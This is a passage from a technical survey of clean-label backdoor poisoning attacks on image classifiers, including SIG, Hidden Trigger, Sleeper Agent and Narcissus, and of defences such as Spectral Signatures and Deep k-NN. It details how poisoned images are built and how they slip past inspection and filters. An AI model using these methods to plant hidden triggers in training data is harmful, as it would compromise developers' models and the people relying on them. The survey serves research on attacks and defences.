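The first version uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce realistic pictures. Its generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ into an image. These vectors form the generator's latent space, which is separate from the classifier's deep features. The attacker finds a vector $z_1$ that approximately reproduces a bird and a vector $z_2$ that does the same for a picture from another class, then generates

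$$x' = G\big((1-\tau)z_1 + \tau z_2\big).$$

With a small $\tau$, the result is a slightly blurred bird that has moved a little towards, say, a frog.

The second version uses an adversarial perturbation, a small change calculated to make a classifier fail. Attackers normally apply these to the inputs of a finished model, but here they apply them to training images. The objective is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \leq \epsilon}\ \ell\big(y, f_s(x')\big),$$

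where $f_s$ is a surrogate model and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. In words, the attacker looks for the nearby image on which the surrogate does worst at predicting the correct label. The attacker never sees the victim's training, so the method relies on the tendency of such perturbations to work on other networks too.

Larger changes to the images made both versions more effective but also made the labels less believable. Turner and colleagues chose strengths at which every image they inspected still matched its label.

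### How many images the attack needs

At that strength, 75 perturbed images were enough for an ASR above 50% on half of the classes. The table includes further figures for single classes from *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry), an earlier version of the paper. All the rates are shares of the target class.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
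| Patch on unaltered images | 75 | 1.5% | Near 0% (airplane) |
| Patch on unaltered images | 1,250 | 25% | Above 50% for one class in ten |
| Perturbation, then patch | 75 | 1.5% | Above 50% for half of the classes |
| Larger perturbation, then patch | 75 | 1.5% | Above 70% (airplane) |
| Perturbation, then faint patches in four corners | 300 | 6% | Above 80% (frog) |

The row for larger perturbations makes the attack look better than it is, because a few of those images appeared to be mislabelled, and the distortion was obvious at the greatest strength. GAN interpolation also beat the baseline, mainly at 75 and 300 images, but by a smaller margin than perturbation did.

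The attacker does not need a close copy of the victim's network. When Turner and colleagues computed perturbations on a surrogate with a very different architecture, trained on another dataset with the same ten classes, the attack was weaker but still far better than the baseline. Even mixing the pixels of two images, which requires no generative model, gave some improvement.

Both methods make images harder to classify, but one works much better because of what the network must learn from the altered images. Suppose that the natural content and the trigger each contribute to the margin, which is the amount by which the score for "bird" exceeds the highest other score. Without the trigger, an ordinary bird has a margin of 4 and a truck has a margin of −4. The trigger must therefore add more than 4 to make the network classify the truck as a bird at test time.

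The network learns almost nothing about the trigger from a patched but otherwise unaltered bird image, because the margin is already 4. Interpolation tends to blur the picture and leave little sign of any class, so the margin may be around 0. A trigger that adds 1 to the margin is then enough for the network to classify the training image correctly, but too little to outweigh the features of a real truck. A perturbation adds features of a wrong class and might lower the margin to −3. The trigger must then add more than 3 for the network to classify the image correctly, and still more for the loss to be low.

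The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Turner and colleagues, who tested it by adding random noise to the poisoned images instead. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot of noise ruined it. This fits the explanation because heavy noise wipes out the natural content, so the model can fit the poisoned images during training with only a weak link to the trigger.

### What the training loss shows

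Turner and colleagues also checked directly whether the network was using the trigger. They poisoned 300 images of automobiles and tracked the network's loss on them throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss was low with the trigger but stayed high without it until the end of training, even though the network classified ordinary test images well. The result was the same for the other classes.

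This gap in loss is good evidence that the network learned the trigger instead of the natural content of those images. However, it does not guarantee a successful attack. Heavily noised images would presumably show the same gap, but they worked poorly as poison.

### Data augmentation and fainter triggers

Developers often train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image, which is called data augmentation. This can move the patch or cut it off, and it reduced the ASR of a single corner patch to nearly zero for almost every class and poisoning rate. Turner and colleagues therefore put the patch in all four corners, so that flipping did not change where the patches were and at least one survived the cropping.

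Augmentation then increased the attack's success. Without augmentation, four patches did little better than one, so the extra pixels don't explain the increase. Turner and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the natural images harder to learn as well, which encourages the network to use the trigger. So if augmentation stops a clean-label attack in a test, the reason may only be that the trigger was badly placed.

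They also made the patch fainter by adding to or subtracting from the original pixels instead of replacing them. For the "dog" class, 75 images were no longer enough, but 300 were. The attacker can use the faint patch in the training data and the full one at test time, as in Blend. Whenever the faint patch had an ASR above 20%, using the full patch at test time raised it to almost 100%. Overall, the attack with faint patches and augmentation needed about 300 images, four times as many as BadNets.

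### SIG: a pattern over the whole image

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, left the natural content alone and changed the trigger. Their attack, SIG, adds a weak signal $v$ to every pixel of some target-class images. For traffic signs the signal was a sine wave,

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right),$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, $m$ is the number of columns, $f$ is the number of waves across the picture and $\Delta$ is the strength. This looks like faint vertical stripes. For handwritten digits they used a gradual change in brightness from one side to the other, which is easy for a network to detect against a plain dark background but would get lost in a photograph.

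In SIG, the attack by Barni and colleagues, the attacker needs neither a surrogate model nor any knowledge of the victim's network. But the images remain easy to classify without the signal, so the attack needs more poisoned images. On digits, with 20% of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 23% to 77% across the four target digits for which they give detailed results. With 40% poisoned, it ranged from 69% to 91%, and a stronger signal at test time raised this to between 90% and 99%. ASR dropped quickly when they poisoned less than 20%. They estimate that SIG needs about ten times as much poison as attacks with wrong labels.

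There is also an upper limit on how many of the target images should carry the signal. Barni and colleagues want the network to treat the signal as sufficient for the target class but not necessary. If too many of the target images carry it, the network may fail to learn what the class looks like. They did not reach this limit on digits, where accuracy on clean images stayed above 97% with 40% of the class poisoned.

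Traffic signs were harder to attack. With 20% of the target class poisoned, reported success ranged from 26% to 73% at the weakest test-time signal and from 78% to 93% at the strongest. These figures are not comparable with an ordinary ASR because they are averages over only the seven classes on which the attack worked best, out of the 15 that were not the target. If the attack had failed completely on the other eight, the average over all 15 would be less than half as high.

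The experiments used different datasets and networks, so they cannot show whether a pattern over the whole image works better than a patch, even though the patch baseline failed with 25% of the class poisoned. They do show that an attacker can succeed without first making the images harder to learn, at least on simple data and with enough poison.

### The choice of images matters

Turner and colleagues picked images at random and made them hard to classify. An attacker can also look for images that are hard already, such as a bird in an unusual pose. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal*. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, describe it, they identified three ways to pick images using a surrogate model:

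- **Loss.** A high loss means that the surrogate finds the label hard to predict.
- **Gradient norm.** This measures how strongly the image would change the model in one training step.
- **Forgetting events.** These are the times during training when the model gets the image wrong after having got it right.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea using SIG on CIFAR-10. They compared four sets of poisoned images of increasing difficulty, each making up 10% of the target class, and the harder images gave a higher ASR. The trigger was also the same for every set, so the difference came from the choice of images.

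They think this is why wrong labels are so effective. A truck labelled "bird" has almost nothing in common with the other images in its class, so it is about as hard to learn as any example an attacker could find. A randomly chosen image of a bird is usually easy to learn, and hard images of birds fall somewhere between the two.

Training a surrogate on every class takes a lot of computation and requires data that the attacker may not have. Nguyen and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who supplies pictures for only one class, such as a plant species that grows in one region. This attacker can run the pictures through a public pre-trained network and pick those whose deep features lie far from the rest of the class. For one CIFAR-10 class, this distance score had a correlation of 0.50 with a measure of difficulty that requires a surrogate trained on every class. Although the correlation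 is only moderate, Nguyen and colleagues report that selecting images this way substantially raised the ASR of several existing attacks. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) applies sample selection to text.

Tests that poison random images can therefore understate the threat. If an attack fails with 300 random images, 300 well-chosen ones might still succeed, so the poisoning rates in the older papers are not the minimum an attack needs. A low ASR after a defence is also weaker evidence that the defence works if the attack was already weak without it.

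### Getting past inspection

These attacks test defences that rely on labels, including manual inspection of the data. Turner and colleagues accept that a filter may still flag some of their images. When they repeated their inspection experiment on the perturbation attack, one poisoned image was among the 20 most suspicious in the training set, and its label looked correct. They then looked at the 20 most suspicious poisoned images from each of their two attacks. Many of the GAN images were badly distorted, but none was clearly mislabelled. Ordinary datasets contain many poor images, so a blurry airplane labelled "airplane" is unlikely to raise suspicion.

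Relabelling the whole dataset would not help against clean-label attacks. Guo and colleagues define these as attacks where the legitimate trainer does the labelling, so the definition already covers a victim who collects unlabelled pictures and pays trusted people to label them.

Correctly labelled poisoned images can still show other signs of a backdoor. They often have the low training loss that Anti-Backdoor Learning uses to detect poisoned data. Turner and colleagues' usual trigger is also a small patch of the kind Neural Cleanse is designed to detect, though SIG's stripes are not. The poisoned images may also form their own group in deep-feature space. In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) found most of them this way among traffic-sign images.

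Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *HaS-Nets*, use a different sign, which is how the loss on each training image changes when the network trains on trusted data. The name stands for "heal and select". In each round, the defender trains the network on the untrusted data and records the loss $\ell_1$ on every image. The defender then trains it for a while on a small trusted set, which should weaken any backdoor, and records the new loss $\ell_2$. The trust score is

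$$\gamma = \ell_1 - \ell_2,$$

which the defender averages with the scores from earlier rounds. Clean images should score well, since training on trusted data helps the network classify them too. Poisoned images should score badly because the network is losing the link between the trigger and the label. The next round uses only images with above-average scores, and the defender permanently removes the worst.

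Ali and colleagues tested this against the GAN version of the label-consistent attack, with 25% of the target class poisoned. ASR fell from 93% to 12% on CIFAR-10, and from 61% to 11% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. If they included test images from the target class when measuring ASR, a model with no backdoor would score about the same as these final rates.

The result makes sense given what Turner and colleagues found about the training loss. Their attack produces images that the network cannot classify without the trigger, so the loss on those images should jump when the trigger stops working. An attacker could make the jump smaller by altering the images less, but this would probably weaken the backdoor.

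Still, this was a fairly easy test, because interpolation is the weaker of Turner and colleagues' two methods and the reported figures do not cover perturbation. The defence also needs a lot of trusted data. For CIFAR-10, Ali and colleagues usually used 8,000 trusted images, 16% of the size of the training set, while Turner and colleagues used 1,024 for inspection. With smaller trusted sets, the defence stopped fewer attacks and clean accuracy was lower.

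## Poisoned images that imitate another image's features

The attacks by Turner et al. and Barni et al. keep the labels correct but put the trigger into the training images, where a careful inspector could find it. An attacker can keep the trigger out of these images by using feature collision, which slightly alters an image so that its deep features match those of a different image.

### One photograph and no trigger

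Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision as a way to attack a single test image. Say the attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a fish, $x_c$, as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, $x_b$, and looks for

$$x_p = \arg\min_{x}\ \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_c)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2.$$

The first term pulls the image's deep features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. The attacker then leaves $x_p$ where the victim will collect it, and an honest labeller labels it as a dog. The attacker never alters the photograph of the fish.

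Training moves the last layer's linear decision boundary until the poisoned image $x_p$ is on the dog side. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) states that the attack succeeds if the fish photograph $x_c$ is closer to $x_p$ than the boundary is, because $x_c$ must then be on the dog side too. Training does not counteract this, because $x_c$ is not in the training set.

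Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target photograph, and the median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The poisoned image rotated the decision boundary between the two classes by an average of 23 degrees.

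The perfect success rate is partly due to the set-up, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could fit almost any labels, including the poison's. With far more examples than weights, the layer might be unable to fit the poison's label, and its decision boundary would then not need to move. Adding cats as a third class did not change the success rate, but the layer still had more weights than examples.

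### From one photograph to a trigger

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash turned feature collision into a backdoor attack. Their poisoned images imitate pictures that carry a trigger, a small patch of random colours. The attacker picks a source class, whose images the model should misclassify, as well as a target class. Let $x_t$ be a picture from the target class and $\tilde{x}_s$ a picture from the source class with the trigger pasted on. The poisoned image is

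$$z = \arg\min_{x}\ \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(\tilde{x}_s)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x-x_t\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

The constraint keeps the change to every pixel value below $\epsilon$, so $z$ still looks like $x_t$. The victim receives $z$ with its correct label. The attacker keeps $\tilde{x}_s$ private and doesn't reveal the trigger until using it on the finished model.

A single poisoned image of this kind might work only for one source image with the trigger in one position. Saha and colleagues therefore made a set of poisoned images that together imitate many source images with the trigger in random positions. They aimed to cover the whole region of feature space where triggered source images lie, including images the attacker has never seen. The idea has since spread beyond images. *DRL-CLBA* (2026), for example, uses feature collision to attack speech classifiers.

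### Why the border moves

A model can learn to respond to a pattern that is absent from its training data. In an example with two deep features, the target class lies at (2,0) and the source class at (−2,0). The trigger adds 4 to the second feature, so triggered source images lie at (−2,4).

A classifier trained on clean data can use the first feature alone as its score, with a positive score meaning the target class. It correctly gives triggered source images a score of −2. If the training set also includes poisoned images that look like the target class and carry its label, but have features at (−2, 4), this score misclassifies them. The sum of the two features classifies all the training images correctly, giving 2 for the target class and the poison and −2 for the source class. Switching to the sum rotates the decision boundary by 45 degrees, which leaves ordinary source images on the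 correct side but puts source images with the trigger on the wrong side.

The last layer could learn the backdoor without training on images that contained the trigger. The frozen layers already mapped triggered images to a separate region of feature space, so training on the poisoned images only had to link that region to the target label.

Saha and colleagues plotted real features for one pair of classes, and the separation was imperfect. Before the attack, most of the triggered source images were on the correct side of the decision boundary. Afterwards, only some of them had crossed it.

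### How well it works

The main experiments used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, such as mountain bikes and iPods. For each pair, Saha and colleagues took a pre-trained AlexNet, an older image network, and trained only its last layer to tell the two classes apart. The training set had 800 clean images of each class plus 100 poisoned images in the target class. The poisoned images made up one in nine of the images with the target label and about 6% of the whole set. The paper gives 12.5% because it compares the poisoned images with the clean target images only. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture.

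Saha and colleagues say in summary that accuracy on triggered source images fell from 98% to 40%, but the averages in their results are 98.7% for the clean model and 43.7% for the poisoned one. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%. Because there are only two classes, every misclassified triggered image goes to the target class, and the ASR is about 56%. Random guessing would give 50%, so on average the trigger made the classifier unreliable on source images more than it let the attacker control its output.

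Using more poisoned images made the attack stronger. The table compares the attack with BadNets in the same setting. It reports accuracy on source images with the trigger added, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Poisoned images | BadNets | Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 42.4% | 43.7% |
| 200 | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 400 | 22.3% | 21.4% |

The differences between the two attacks are much smaller than the variation between pairs of classes, which was around 15 points. Using correct labels and a hidden trigger therefore reduced this attack's success very little. Turner and colleagues' plain patch did far worse than BadNets, but an attacker who knows the frozen network can give the poisoned images the features the attack needs.

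Trigger size mattered a lot. Accuracy on triggered images fell to 11.8% when the patch's width and height were doubled, though a patch that large sometimes covers the object itself, and was 63% when they were halved. The limit on pixel changes mattered much less. Accuracy stayed between 42% and 46% when the limit was halved or doubled.

A classifier with only two classes is an easy case for the attacker. Saha and colleagues also trained the last layer on 20 classes, with 400 poisoned images added to the target class. The ASR for a single source class was 69%. When they tried to make the trigger work on images from all the other classes, the ASR fell to 31%, compared with 5% by chance. The 31% figure is closer to the usual definition of ASR. Guo and colleagues consider the restriction to one source class a general drawback of feature collision, which SIG does not share.

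In a later test, some of the same researchers trained the last layer on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 600 poisoned images (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, 2022). The attack success rate for the chosen source class was 35% on ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, 61% on ViT-Base and 84% on CaiT. The last two are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The poisoned images made up only 0.05% of the training set but roughly a third of the target class, because each class had about 1,200 clean images.

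### What an inspector can find

The poisoned training images have correct labels and contain no repeated patch for a person to find. Even a defender who suspects an attack cannot work out from the images what the trigger looks like. Visual inspection is therefore less effective against this attack than against Turner and colleagues' method.

The remaining clue would be an odd-looking image. Saha and colleagues say the poison is almost impossible to detect by eye and print examples, but they did not measure how often people notice it. In earlier feature-collision work, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of an airplane into pictures of frogs and conceded that some of the results looked disturbed.

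The trigger must appear at test time, so a defender can look for it then. Subramanya and colleagues used heatmaps to find the parts of an image that most influence the model's answer. On vision transformers, the most influential area was usually the trigger, and covering that area with a black square reduced the attack success rate on ViT-Base from 61% to 16%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 79% to 77%. On ResNet50, the heatmap missed the trigger, and the same defence slightly raised the attack success rate, to 37%. The defender also needs to know roughly how large the trigger is.

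### The test with Spectral Signatures

Saha and colleagues ran Tran and colleagues' spectral filter on their own ten pairs. They made the task easier by applying the filter only to the poisoned class, and set it to remove 135 of that class's 900 images. It could therefore have removed all 100 poisoned images along with 35 clean ones.

| Pairs of classes | Poisoned images removed (of 100) | Clean images removed (of 800) |
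|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs | 0 | 135 |
| One pair | 8 | 127 |
| One pair | 55 | 80 |

Deleting 135 images at random would have removed about 15 poisoned ones from each pair. The filter removed fewer than that in nine of the ten pairs, which a weak signal alone would not explain. The poisoned images must have scored consistently lower than the clean ones, meaning they were closer to the middle of the class along the direction the filter measured.

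The filter can miss these poisoned images even though they imitate a different class. It compares images only within the target class, along the direction in which they vary most, and that direction may have nothing to do with the source class or the trigger. For Tran and colleagues' guarantee to apply when a ninth of the class is poisoned, the averages of the clean and poisoned images would have to be more than seven times as far apart as the largest standard deviation in any direction. Saha and colleagues report little separation between their poisoned and clean target images.

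The frozen network may be partly responsible. Tran and colleagues expected training to amplify the trigger in the deep features, but here training changed only the last layer, so the poison could not change the features. Two later papers suggest that freezing matters. *ASSET* (2023) finds that clean and poisoned images overlap more in transfer learning than in ordinary training, even for BadNets and Blend. According to *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), clean and poisoned images are clearly separated after fine-tuning a whole network on poisoned data, but are hard to tell apart after fine-tuning only the last part.

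Saha and colleagues report no comparable test of the filter on BadNets poison, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from feature collision and how much from the frozen layers. Either way, a developer who trains only the last layer of a public network should not rely on the filter.

### Comparing labels in feature space

A poisoned image that imitates another class has the label of one class and features close to those of the other. A check that compares labels with features may therefore catch it, even though a person would approve the label.

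In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed a defence that compares each training image with the $k$ images whose deep features are nearest. The defender deletes the image if its label differs from the most common label among those $k$ images. The value of $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisoned images. Otherwise, a group of poisoned images could supply the most common label among one another's neighbours, and the defender would keep them.

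The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 against 16 sets of 50 poisoned images made with Shafahi and colleagues' method. It removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones, and none of the attacks succeeded afterwards. A simpler filter, which deletes the images farthest from the centre of their own class, removed 395 of the poisoned images, and half of the attacks still worked.

Peri and colleagues did not test Hidden Trigger poison. Their method would work in the two-feature example, because the clean images nearest to the poison at (−2,4) are the source-class images at (−2,0). If real poison stops partway between the classes, most of its neighbours may share its label, and the method would miss it. They also computed the features with a network trained only on clean data. A defender whose network was trained on the poison might get different neighbours.

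### Why the attack needs the victim's network

The attack depends on $\varphi$ changing little after the attacker computes the collision. Shafahi and colleagues tested what happens when it does change by retraining all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network with one poisoned frog whose features matched those of an airplane. After retraining, the poisoned frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, the airplane's were still close to those of other airplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved. The collision had exploited a flaw in the early layers, and training on the correctly labelled frog repaired it.

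The two-feature example shows the same thing for a trigger. A victim who trains only the last layer cannot move the poison away from (−2,4), so the border has to turn. If all the layers can change, the network can instead move the poison to (2,0), with the rest of the target class. The border then stays where it was, and triggered source images at (−2,4) are still classified correctly. In BadNets the link between poison and trigger is in the pixels, so any network can learn it. The poison in a hidden-trigger attack shares no pixels with the trigger and is linked to it only through the old $\varphi$.

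Shafahi and colleagues partly overcame this by using about 50 poisoned images, made from different originals, each with a faint copy of the chosen image blended in. The blended copy made it harder for the network to separate the poison from the chosen image. About 60% of attacks on one pair of classes then succeeded. Training shifted the chosen image's features into the wrong class, while the border between the classes still barely moved. The attack failed when all the poison came from a single original. Even these networks started from weights already trained on the task.

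Saha and colleagues tested a milder change. They computed the collisions on an earlier layer of AlexNet, then compared victims who retrained different numbers of layers. Accuracy on triggered images was 50% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 65% when the victim retrained the last three, so the attack weakened but did not disappear. A victim who trains from scratch does not use the attacker's $\varphi$ at all. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) measured an average ASR of only 4% for Hidden Trigger on CIFAR-10 networks trained this way.

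Hidden Trigger also becomes much less effective when the victim's frozen network differs from the attacker's. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the attack with a success rate of 69%, which fell to 2% when the victim used a different architecture.

An attacker can reduce this dependence by computing collisions on several networks at once. Goldblum and colleagues also describe attacks that target a single image by surrounding it with poisoned images in feature space. The border between classes is flat, so if all the poisoned images are on one side of it, the target is too, and none of them has to match the target's features exactly. They consider the threat realistic because most transfer learning starts from a few standard public models.

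## Clean-label attacks on models trained from scratch

Feature collision fails against a victim who trains from scratch because the attacker computes it on layers that the victim never uses. Later attacks avoid this problem in two ways. Sleeper Agent keeps the trigger out of the training images, as Hidden Trigger does, but fits the poison to the training process instead of to one fixed set of features. Narcissus and Checkerboard add a faint trigger to the training images, using a pattern that most networks learn easily.

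### Sleeper Agent: matching the direction of training

Ideally, the attacker would train a network on some altered images, measure how well the trigger works, and adjust the images to make it work better. But each adjustment would mean working backwards through a whole training run, which takes far too much computation for a deep network, so Souri and colleagues use a shortcut.

A network learns in many small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines the direction of each one. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient on source-class images that carry the trigger and the target label. This is the gradient that a dirty-label attack would produce. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient on the poisoned images, which carry no trigger and have correct labels. The attacker alters the poisoned images slightly to minimise

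$$A = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}.$$

$A$ is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If $A$ is small, a step that helps the network classify the poison correctly also moves triggered images towards the target class.

Suppose a network has only two weights and $g_{\text{adv}}$ is (3,4). An unaltered target-class image with gradient (4,−3) gives $A=1$, so a small training step on it barely changes the loss on triggered images. If the attacker alters the image until its gradient is (4,3), $A$ falls to 0.04, and a small step on it lowers that loss by 96% as much as a step on the mislabelled images would.

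The gradient covers the weights of every layer, so the attack does not need any layer to stay fixed, but it does depend on the weights' current values. The attacker starts with a surrogate trained on clean data, while the victim's network learns from poisoned data and ends up with different weights. Images that match the gradient on the surrogate may not match it on the victim's network. To reduce this mismatch, Souri and colleagues retrain the surrogate several times while making the poison, each time on the images as modified so far. This raised the ASR from 63% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 22% to 44% on ImageNet.

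They also poison the target-class images with the largest gradients. With retraining but randomly chosen images, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 59%.

The 85% result took 500 poisoned images, which is 1% of the training set and 10% of the target class. The ASR was 50% with 100 images and 25% with 50. These figures count only images from one source class, and they varied a lot between pairs of classes. In the same setting, Hidden Trigger and the attack of Turner and colleagues each averaged about 4%. However, Souri and colleagues had made the Turner patch faint enough to meet their limit on pixel changes, so that attack was not tested at full strength.

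The attacker in these experiments has the training data, and in the main tests their surrogate has the same architecture as the victim's network. When Souri and colleagues made the poison on a single network and tested it on other architectures, the average ASR was 30%. Using several surrogates raised it to 54%, even though none of them shared the victim's architecture.

Most clean-label attacks have to poison the target class, but gradient alignment can use correctly labelled images from any class. When the poisoned images were spread over all classes, the ASR was 42% with 1% of the training set poisoned and 67% with 3%. A defender who searches the target class for a hidden group of poisoned images would then find only some of them.

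Souri and colleagues tried six defences on the main version of the attack, with these results on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | What it does | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85% | 92% |
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small trigger | 85% | 92% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of images and labels | 70% | 91% |
| STRIP | Rejects test images whose predicted class survives blending with other images | 63% | 92% |
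| Spectral Signatures | Deletes outliers in deep features | 37% | 90% |
| Activation Clustering | Looks for two clusters in each class | 15% | 72% |
| DPSGD | Limits the influence of each example and adds noise during training | 13% | 70% |

The two defences that nearly stopped the attack lowered accuracy by about 20 points, more than most developers would accept. Spectral Signatures offers the best compromise, but the trigger still worked on 37% of source images, which is a serious problem. Spectral Signatures did much better here than on Hidden Trigger poison. Training every layer may have made the poison stand out more, but the two tests also used different networks and datasets.

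Neural Cleanse did not flag the target class in any run, even though the trigger is a small patch. This is probably because the attack trains the patch to work on images from only one class.

### Narcissus: a trigger that resembles the target class

*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that requires examples of only the target class. The attacker could be someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a face-recognition dataset and may not know who else is in it. A general idea of the task is enough for them to collect similar public pictures, such as other people's faces. They train a surrogate model on the public pictures and then briefly on the target class.

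The attacker uses the surrogate to find one faint pattern that, when added to target-class images, increases the surrogate's confidence in that class. Turner and colleagues' perturbation has the opposite effect. The pattern is also the trigger. The attacker adds it to a few target-class training images without changing their labels, then adds a stronger version to other images at test time.

A network should learn little about the trigger from an image that is already easy to classify, so it is not obvious why this works. Zeng and colleagues argue that a little poison is enough because their pattern already resembles what networks associate with the class. An arbitrary patch has no connection to the class at first, so the network needs a lot of poison to learn one. This is plausible, but they leave a full explanation to later theoretical work.

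On CIFAR-10, poisoning 25 images, or 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set, gave an ASR of 97%. BadNets reached 88% with the same number of mislabelled images, while no other clean-label attack exceeded 6%. On PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 public figures, three poisoned images gave an ASR of 99.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, 50 poisoned images gave 86%. Those 50 images were also 0.05% of the training set, but they made up a tenth of the target class because each class has only 500 images.

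These figures count images from all the other classes, which is a harder test than Sleeper Agent's. But Zeng and colleagues tripled the trigger's strength at test time and tried only one target class per dataset. The attacker did not need to guess the victim's architecture. Across nine combinations of surrogate and victim networks on CIFAR-10, the lowest ASR was 82%.

Earlier clean-label attacks can also reach a high ASR if the attacker poisons enough of the target class. Patches, blended patterns and the attack of Turner and colleagues all passed 90% when Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of the class. Unlike Narcissus, these attacks then lowered accuracy on clean images of that class, from 94% to about 85%, which a developer who checked each class separately might notice.

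Most of the defences they tried on CIFAR-10 did poorly:

- **Neural Cleanse** flagged no class. The trigger covers the whole image, and the patterns that the method recovered for clean classes did too, so the target class did not stand out.
- **Fine-pruning** reduced the ASR from 97% to 91% at best. The trigger may use the same neurons as real target-class images.
- **I-BAU**, which repeatedly searches for a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, worked better but erratically. It removes most earlier attacks in one round, but this backdoor sometimes survived 100.
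- **Anti-Backdoor Learning** left the ASR at 98%. It isolated 500 images as suspiciously easy to learn, and none of them was poisoned.

Only 25 images in the whole training set are poisoned, which makes them harder for Anti-Backdoor Learning to find. But when Zeng and colleagues poisoned ten times as many, the method still isolated only three of them, so the trigger apparently does not cause the rapid fall in loss that the method relies on.

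One defence did work against the original attack. It looks for fine, rapidly varying pixel patterns, which are rare in natural photographs, and it identified every poisoned image. Zeng and colleagues then adapted the attack by restricting its trigger to smoother patterns, and the detection rate fell to 59%. The detector did not stop the adapted attack, which still had an ASR of 90%. However, this attack poisoned 0.8% of the training set, sixteen times the original rate, and clean accuracy was about two points lower than without an attack.

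### Real objects as triggers

An attacker cannot always edit an image before the model receives it, for instance when a security camera sends its pictures straight to a face-recognition system. Zeng and colleagues showed in a video that a patch version of their trigger could work when displayed on a phone screen in front of a camera, but they gave no success rate. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) uses ordinary objects as triggers instead. In its example, an employee puts on a particular pair of sunglasses and the system identifies the employee as the chief executive.

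The attacker takes correctly labelled pictures of the target class, without the trigger object, and changes them faintly so that training on them has the same effect as training on mislabelled photographs of the source class with the object. The most successful version matches gradients and is essentially an improved Sleeper Agent. Another matches the average deep features of the poisoned images to those of the photographs, whereas Hidden Trigger matches features between pairs of images.

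The victims in these experiments start from a pre-trained network rather than training from scratch, and either train only the last layer or retrain every layer. Retraining every layer defeated Hidden Trigger, whose attack success rate was about 1% or less. The table gives the results for this setting, which is harder for the attacker. Each attack used between 26 and 30 poisoned images, and the clean-label attacks altered a tenth of the images in the target class.

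| Trigger | Gradient matching, correct labels | Feature matching, correct labels | Real photographs, wrong labels | Object pasted in digitally, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 17.3% |
| Fake beard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59.5% |
| Tennis ball | 75.3% | 59.2% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Phone | 61.5% | 32.2% | 56.4% | 1.2% |

Pasting the same picture of an object into the training data works badly because the real object changes in size, position and lighting. Sunglasses and beards always appear in the same part of a face, which makes them easier triggers than a tennis ball lying somewhere near a cat.

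Gradient matching did about as well as mislabelled photographs for the first three triggers and about five points better for the phone, though each figure is an average of only three runs. The clean-label figures may also be somewhat too high, because Dao and colleagues measured the ASR on all of their trigger photographs, including the half they had used to make the poison. They tried only one pair of classes for each trigger.

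The attacker in this work needs the training data, photographs of the source class with the trigger object, and knowledge of the victim's architecture. With a tennis ball as the trigger, poison made for one architecture had an ASR of at most 2.4% on any other. Poison made on four architectures together had an ASR between 87% and 94% on the three convolutional networks and 37% on the small transformer. That test does not show whether the poison would work on an architecture outside those four.

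Dao and colleagues tried 15 defences, and most failed. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE removed some of the poisoned images but often deleted many clean ones too. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the model on trusted images, worked well.

### Checkerboard: no surrogate model

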